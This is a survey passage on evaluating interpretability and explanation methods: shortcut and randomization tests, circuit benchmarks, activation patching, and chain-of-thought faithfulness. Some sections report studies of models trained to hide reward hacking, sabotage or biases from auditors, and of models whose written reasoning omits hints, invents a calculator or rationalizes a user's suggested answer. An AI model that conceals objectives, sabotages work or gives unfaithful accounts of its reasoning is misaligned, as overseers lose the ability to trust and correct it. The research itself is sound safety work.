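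Every method struggled to reveal a less visible shortcut, a blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A tag can also go unnoticed if nobody suspects it, because a person may look only at images without one. On such images, three of the methods produced different maps for the tag-using and normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* therefore concludes that the methods can't reliably reveal unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations from the two kinds of network and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods.

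Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed network. For a network that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 in only one group, which had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names. The explanations made people less confident in the faulty network, but most didn't reject it.

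### Networks with nothing to find

An untrained network with random weights is another known case, because it has learned nothing. If a method produces the same map for it as for a trained network, the map can't reflect what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the real labels.

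The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed in the first test, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed scores dropped to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, which helps explain why the bird stayed visible.

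Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what failing the earlier test means. They point out that its images made similar maps likely for trained and random networks. A handwritten digit on a blank background, for example, is the only thing to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. They designed tasks where the right map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier test, passed this one because its map highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random network.

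Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise passes. The usual measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method produces random speckle, the covariance is about zero, so the two maps look completely different and the method gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

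The other problem is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the scrambled upper part. If $\varphi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling, so the two maps should look somewhat alike. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its outputs stayed significantly correlated with the original ones.

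This second argument can't explain why guided backpropagation barely changed when all the weights were random, though Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat three gradient methods in a test that covers up parts of the image. Failing a randomization test is therefore a reason to investigate a method rather than discard it. Passing is even weaker evidence, since a method that outputs noise would also pass.

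### Readable features from random transformers

The same control exposes a weakness in work on internal features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few internal features, on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on versions of each model with random weights. Another language model then described what activated each feature, and the researchers measured how well those descriptions picked out the words on which the feature was active.

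Trained and random transformers had similar scores in many settings, particularly with the larger models. The descriptions failed in one control, which gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The other random networks still gave each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder could find a feature for "volcano" even though the network had learned nothing about volcanoes.

In random networks, however, the features tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, whereas the later layers of trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has recovered anything the model learned. The scores of the descriptions accurately measured readability, but a feature for a single word is very readable even in a random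 network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general remedy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The proposal is to apply the same explanation method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies of it. If $k$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

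$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 7 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would not usually count as significant. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained network. The test requires no retraining, so it is feasible for large models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. In BERT, a much-studied language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies significantly only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small model. The word vectors that enter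 the first layer explained about 45% of the variation, but probes on the last trained layers clearly beat those on random layers.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite these results, because random layers pass on enough about the words for a probe to recognize "terrible" by itself. Comparing trained layers with random ones separates what a network computes from what was already in its input, which testing a probe only against guessing can't do.

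An explanation that beats random networks may not be the only one that fits the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The explanations "the first unit produces the output" and "the second unit produces the output" fit the normal behaviour equally well. Only changing the units one at a time shows that the output depends on both.

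### Programs and secrets built into transformers

Researchers can also decide in advance what a network computes. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the computation is known. These weights look unlike those that ordinary training produces, so InterpBench, a 2024 collection, contains small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Both can show whether a method finds the right parts of a network, but their programs are far simpler than what a large language model computes.

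Tests on large models usually plant a behaviour instead, so the testers know what the model tends to do but not how it does it. In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game with a language model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recall in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have released a copy of the model for others to study.

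Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

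| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
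| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals, and they were no better than ordinary chat without a helper model to write varied prompts. The five tools that read or change activations averaged 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, these five tools scored 3 to 4 percentage points below chat.

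A tool can produce relevant output and still have a low success rate. For the model that faked coding solutions, a sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. In another case, the autoencoder's features led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent then found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 with chat alone. With two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15.

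Sheshadri and colleagues therefore measured usefulness to an investigator, not faithfulness. Because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior, the success rates also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

Another Anthropic test did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher who didn't know which was which studied the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The chance of doing that by coin toss is 1 in 32.

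The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The case was easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide what they were doing. The evidence also came from what the models did and wrote, so the result has little bearing on methods that explain the models' internal workings.

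### From planted mechanisms to ordinary models

*AuditBench* provides some direct evidence on how far such results carry over, because it contains the same 14 behaviours in models trained in four ways. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, and tools that helped on the easiest kind often reduced success on the hardest. Since results don't always carry over between two ways of planting the same behaviour, it would be rash to assume that they apply to behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that ordinary models may be harder to investigate, because brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network's activations.

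Planted marks in images are also unusual, because a watermark sits in one place and determines the label by itself, while an ordinary network may combine hundreds of weak cues from across the picture. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that such settings may seem primitive compared with real data, but recommends them as a check before deployment. Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because a method that can't find the only thing a network uses is unlikely to do better when there are many. People can also deliberately build models that mislead attribution methods, and these tests don't cover such models.

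Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing a method on the user's own problem. A hospital that wants to explain its X-ray network could train another one on the same images with a planted mark, and check whether the chosen method finds it. This test is closer to the real use because the images and the type of network stay the same. But the developers still have to choose the mark, and the results for blur and watermarks suggest that a method can find one kind of shortcut and miss another.

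## Tests that alter the input or the network

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, but researchers can still test an explanation by changing the input or the network. If a heatmap highlights a word, they delete the word and see whether the prediction changes. If a circuit includes a particular attention head, they replace that head's activation and run the network again. In both cases, whether the explanation passes can depend on how they set up the test.

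### Removing what an explanation highlights

Suppose an explanation of a text classifier highlights a set of words, $R$. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the text $x$. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such explanations, uses two measures:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The text $x^{R}$ contains only the highlighted words, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains all the others. Good highlights have a low sufficiency score, meaning the highlighted words support the prediction by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the prediction loses support without them.

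*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines a measure for lists of feature scores, called infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop, so low infidelity means the predicted drop is close to the actual one.

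These measures can conflict even on a tiny model. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two inputs is present, and both are present. An explanation that names only the first input gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the model still outputs 1 with that input alone. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the model also outputs 1 without that input. If the model needs both inputs to output 1, the same explanation fails on sufficiency and gets a perfect score on comprehensiveness.

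For the model that needs only one of its two inputs, the scores that do best on infidelity depend on what the tester removes. If the tester removes one input at a time, the output never changes, so scores of zero for both inputs are perfect. If the tester always removes both together, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. If the tester is equally likely to remove the first input, the second, or both, no pair of scores is perfect, and the best pair gives each input 1/3.

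Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features in which three explanations of one prediction each win on a different measure:

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency of the top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of the top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

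Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't especially unusual. The first explanation correctly gives the effect of removing each feature on its own, but its top two features do little to support the prediction without the others.

### Inputs the model never saw in training

A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change simply because the text is unfamiliar. People can also exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects texts with missing words and changes the model's output only on those, so the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. This procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words in one dataset from 0.05 to 0.65.

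Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliarity of altered images affects a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which reduced a trained network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, so the first network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

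ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests explanation methods that rank pixels by importance. It uses a method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, greys out the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the more the accuracy should fall. To check the idea, its developers generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the removals reached the informative features.

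On three image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation hurt performance less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random removal. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which respectively take the average square and the variance of the scores over noisy copies of the image, did far better. The treatment of negative scores may have been part of the problem, because squaring the basic methods' scores before ranking the pixels made those methods slightly better than random.

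However, the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a network detects cancer entirely from a timestamp on the X-ray, and the heatmap correctly highlights the timestamp. Once the timestamp is greyed out in every image, a new network may learn to recognize the tumour instead. In that case accuracy stays high, and the heatmap fails the test despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is removed. A large fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a method found informative pixels, but a small fall or none is ambiguous.

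ROAR also measures which inputs matter for accuracy over a whole dataset rather than for a particular prediction, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out. It may also favour smooth heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method on small photographs. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap, although smoothing adds no information about the network.

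### Adding noise to a tree ensemble's inputs

Testers can also add random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output moves. This measure is called the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling, but Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models*, found a version that they can compute exactly for tree ensembles:

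$$\mathrm{PGI}^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x'_k) - f(x))^2\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $x'_k$ is the input after independent noise has changed the top $k$ features. The square makes the calculation possible because an ensemble's output is a sum of leaf values, so its square is a sum of products of two leaf values. For each pair of leaves, the algorithm then needs only the probability that the noisy input reaches both. An input reaches a leaf only if certain features lie within certain ranges, and because the noise is independent, the algorithm can multiply the probabilities for the separate features. For an ensemble with $n$ nodes, each term takes $O(n^2)$ time. Sampling for about as long typically gave errors of 2% to 30%.

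Gajewski and colleagues also used the measure to rank features, adding at each step the one that most increased the gap. They compared this ranking with SHAP on data about wine quality and Californian house prices. Their ranking consistently got higher PGI² scores for ensembles of up to 40 trees, but for single trees it did so only when the noise in the test was large enough. This is weak evidence against SHAP because, as they more or less concede, their ranking was designed to do well on this measure.

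They therefore also compared how consistently each method picked out the same few features across a dataset. The results were mixed. On the housing ensemble, SHAP was generally more concise unless the new method used very large noise. Neither comparison shows which ranking is more faithful in general. The new method uses noise to measure sensitivity around one input, while SHAP measures departure from an average. Independent noise can also produce combinations of features that never occur.

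### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflicts between measures of faithfulness to an incomplete definition of the term. Without a stated claim about the model, a highlighted word could mean either that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to support the prediction.

Each measure fills the gap with three choices: the altered inputs, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the results.

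| Measure | Altered inputs | What favours the explanation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted features remain | Support for the prediction stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The highlighted features are gone | Support falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Random changes | The predicted change is close to the actual one | Average |
| PGI | Noise in the top-ranked features | The output moves in either direction | Average over noise and numbers of features |

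On this account, it makes sense to ask which measure is correct only after stating what the explanation is for. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of the explanation methods themselves, calling the question of which one is correct "usually ill-posed".

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and report frequent calls for unified evaluation standards. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* presents infidelity as an "objective" measure and shows that many existing methods minimize it, but under different choices of random change to the input. Researchers therefore can't use infidelity to choose the best of those methods until they decide which changes to make, which is the kind of choice that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

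Their argument is convincing for the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since a user can say which claim they need. But it doesn't excuse a test whose score falls only because the altered text is unlike the text the model was trained on, since such a test measures the intended claim badly. Common standards could help with that problem even if no single measure suits every purpose.

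### Patching a known circuit

The measures so far alter the input or retrain the model. To test claims about internal computation, researchers change the model's activations. Their usual example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should answer "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others make it less likely as an answer, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

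To measure one head's effect by activation patching, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Run it on a counterfactual sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right answer is "John", and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, replace the head's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
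4. Record the difference between the two names' scores again. The change is the head's effect.

Ablation follows the same procedure but replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many sentences. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, as an argument for patching, that the replacement is a value the head really produces for some input, which may not be true of zero. But the later layers still receive a mixture of activations from two sentences, so patching doesn't entirely avoid unfamiliar cases. The counterfactual also determines what the test measures. If the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model tells the right name from a random name, which is a different task.

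To test the whole circuit, the researcher patches everything outside it and checks whether the model still prefers "Mary". Mueller and colleagues score the result as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two names' scores, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part patched. If the difference is 4 in the full network, −4 with everything patched and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit scores 7/8. It can also score above 1. A circuit that leaves out heads working against "Mary" might produce a difference of 6 and score 1.25.

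Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore has two measures, both calculated over circuits of many sizes. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of $f$, and a higher CPR means the circuits do the task better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1, and a lower CMD means the circuits behave more like the full model, including its mistakes.

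### Results on the benchmark

Finding a circuit by exact patching takes a separate run for every connection, so many methods use gradients to estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching takes one gradient step, and a variant based on Integrated Gradients takes several. These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, with results for a small model whose circuit they knew because they had trained it in:

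| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

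The integrated-gradients method did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, and it did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of this. They also point out that exact patching tests connections one at a time, and the effects it measures may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

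Newer methods have raised the scores, but it is still unclear which is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods gave the best CPR scores in the competition, including 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Filtering out connections whose effects changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD scores. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

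*Matryoshka attribution*, which mainly reports CPR, led the public leaderboard in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so this score suggests that its circuits exaggerate the behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* to circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. It attributes most of the *Matryoshka attribution* circuits' advantage in CPR to overshooting. On CMD, the average distance across its results is about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for *Matryoshka attribution*. Someone who wants to know which parts promote a behaviour might still prefer the circuits with high CPR, but those circuits describe the full model poorly.

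### Testing neurons and autoencoder features

MIB's other track tests whether an internal feature stands for a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. To test this, researchers find activations that might represent the carry and replace them with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of examples in which the output changes as predicted:

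| Variable and model | Learned directions | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carrying a one, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

The learned directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions in activation space to pass this kind of test. DAS has an advantage because it uses the hypothesis during training, which the autoencoders did not. Even so, a program that selected autoencoder features for each variable did no better than one that selected neurons. "Neuron" here means any single entry of an activation vector, including in the residual stream, so this result bears only partly on the dispute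 over neurons inside MLPs. It does suggest that training an autoencoder did not help with variables that researchers could already name. The low scores for carrying may mean that these models add in some other way.

In the 2025 competition, versions of DAS with nonlinear functions raised the score for continents on Llama from 75 to 83 or 84. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't contain. A high score may therefore come partly from what the function learned rather than from the model, which is also a problem with probes.

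### Backup parts and rival circuits

Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name mover heads in the IOI circuit reduced the preference for "Mary" surprisingly little, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. Researchers call this the Hydra effect.

Suppose one head adds 2 to the output, and a backup head adds only whatever is missing from that 2. Ablating the first head doesn't change the output, because the backup then adds the 2, and ablating the backup doesn't change it either, because the backup was adding 0. Ablating both lowers the output by 2. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the first head supplied the whole 2 in the normal run.

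Single ablations can also exaggerate a part's importance. Take the three-unit network from the first section, whose units contribute 1.5, 2 and −2 when A and B are both 1:

| Units set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | −0.5 |
| Second | −1 |
| Third | 3 |
| Second and third | 1 |

Removing the second or third unit alone has the largest effect on the output, but removing both has no effect, because the first unit gives the right output without them. The first unit's sub-network would therefore pass a sufficiency test for this input, and so would the whole network. The test doesn't show which of these two circuits is the right description.

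The XOR network from the first section has the same problem on a larger scale, with 85 perfect sub-networks. Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and looked for activations that behaved like each algorithm's variables under patching. More than one algorithm passed this test, and a single algorithm could match the network in more than one place. Adding requirements, such as choosing the smallest circuit, can reduce the number of candidates. But the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on, and if the network has redundant parts, several circuits may tie for smallest.

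### What an intervention can establish

Patching measures how much the output changes when a component's activation is replaced with a chosen value on chosen inputs. If the output changes, the component can affect it under those conditions. If it doesn't, the component may be idle, a backup may have replaced it, or two of its effects may have cancelled. Patching components in combination helps to tell these cases apart, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and more than 67 million subsets.

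Interventions are more convincing when they produce a specific new answer that the explanation predicted. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless those features represented the state. The predicted answer of 32 in the addition test is convincing for the same reason. Such tests need a hypothesis about what a part represents, and finding a circuit doesn't provide one. Programs can now locate many circuits automatically, but according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, working out what the parts do still largely requires human analysis.

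## A language model's own account of its reasoning

Working out what the parts of a circuit do is slow, whereas a language model can explain any of its answers in plain words within seconds. Because it was trained on many good explanations written by people, its own tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

A language model can give an account of its reasoning before or after it answers. Reasoning models first write out steps, called a chain of thought. The model takes this text as input when it produces each later token, so the text can influence the answer. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

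Both the steps a model writes before its answer and the explanation it gives afterwards can differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model passes activations through dozens of layers to produce each token, and none of that computation appears in the text. The model could compute an answer in those layers and then write steps that lead to it. A later explanation could in principle be accurate, because attention heads can still read the activations at earlier positions, but ordinary training doesn't check whether the explanation matches those activations.

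### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation behind that answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

Their attribution graph, which traces how internal features led to an output token, shows two parallel paths instead. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry.

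The explanation is partly right, since the school method also uses a memorized sum of 6 and 9. But it leaves out the estimate and adds a carrying step that the researchers didn't find. They suggest the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while a different process produced the circuit that adds.

They first traced the sum on its own. Because the model might have worked differently in conversation, they also traced the 95 in the exchange that included the explanation, and found the same features. Still, the graph describes a replacement model with some error, which could hide a carrying step. Their reported intervention on the 6-and-9 feature used another prompt, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature helps the model predict the year 1995. When they swapped it for a feature that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to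 1998. This is good evidence of what the feature does, but it doesn't rule out carrying in the original sum.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that the model wrote before answering. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model did compute it from the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The model wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

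In a third problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication still to come. Suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8.

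A simpler test, without a graph, supports the same conclusion. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning about the cosine consistently arrived at the new suggestion, but the model still found that the square root of 64 was 8 whatever the user suggested.

These cases can't show how common such reasoning is, because the researchers designed the problems with a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, since the method takes attention as given.

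### How often models mention a hint

To estimate how common the problem is, researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. They then count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer.

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained specifically to reason at length. They used six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in metadata, and information the model should not have had. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so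 length doesn't indicate a full account.

Young then tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint.

| Study | Model or type of hint | Changed answers where the model acknowledged the hint |
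|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |
| Young | Suggestions from the user, all models | 53.9% |
| Young | Consistency with an earlier answer, all models | 35.5% |

Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Because the rate differed so much between families, the results are weak evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026.

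The rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This variation is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could explain small differences between models or between the two studies.

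A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most things. A keyword search can also count reasoning in which the model mentions a hint without admitting to following it. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer, because they get a much less complete account.

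### Whether the model needed the hint to reason

A changed answer shows that the hint affected the output, but not that the model needed to reason about it in writing. A model can follow a hint such as "I think it's C" within its layers, with no intermediate steps to write down. The hint might also lead the model to consider C first and find a sound argument for it. So a model that omits a simple hint from its written reasoning might still have to write down a complicated plan in order to carry it out.

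Some evidence supports this objection. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues shortened Claude models' reasoning, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it. The effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. If a model gives the same answer after most of its reasoning is cut, the answer didn't depend on the missing text, which may reveal little about how the model reached it. The written steps are part of the computation if a mistake added to them carries through to the answer. Written reasoning should therefore be more informative on tasks that the model can't do without it.

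Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which leaves a discrepancy to discuss, while a helpful hint points to an answer the model can justify without mentioning the hint.

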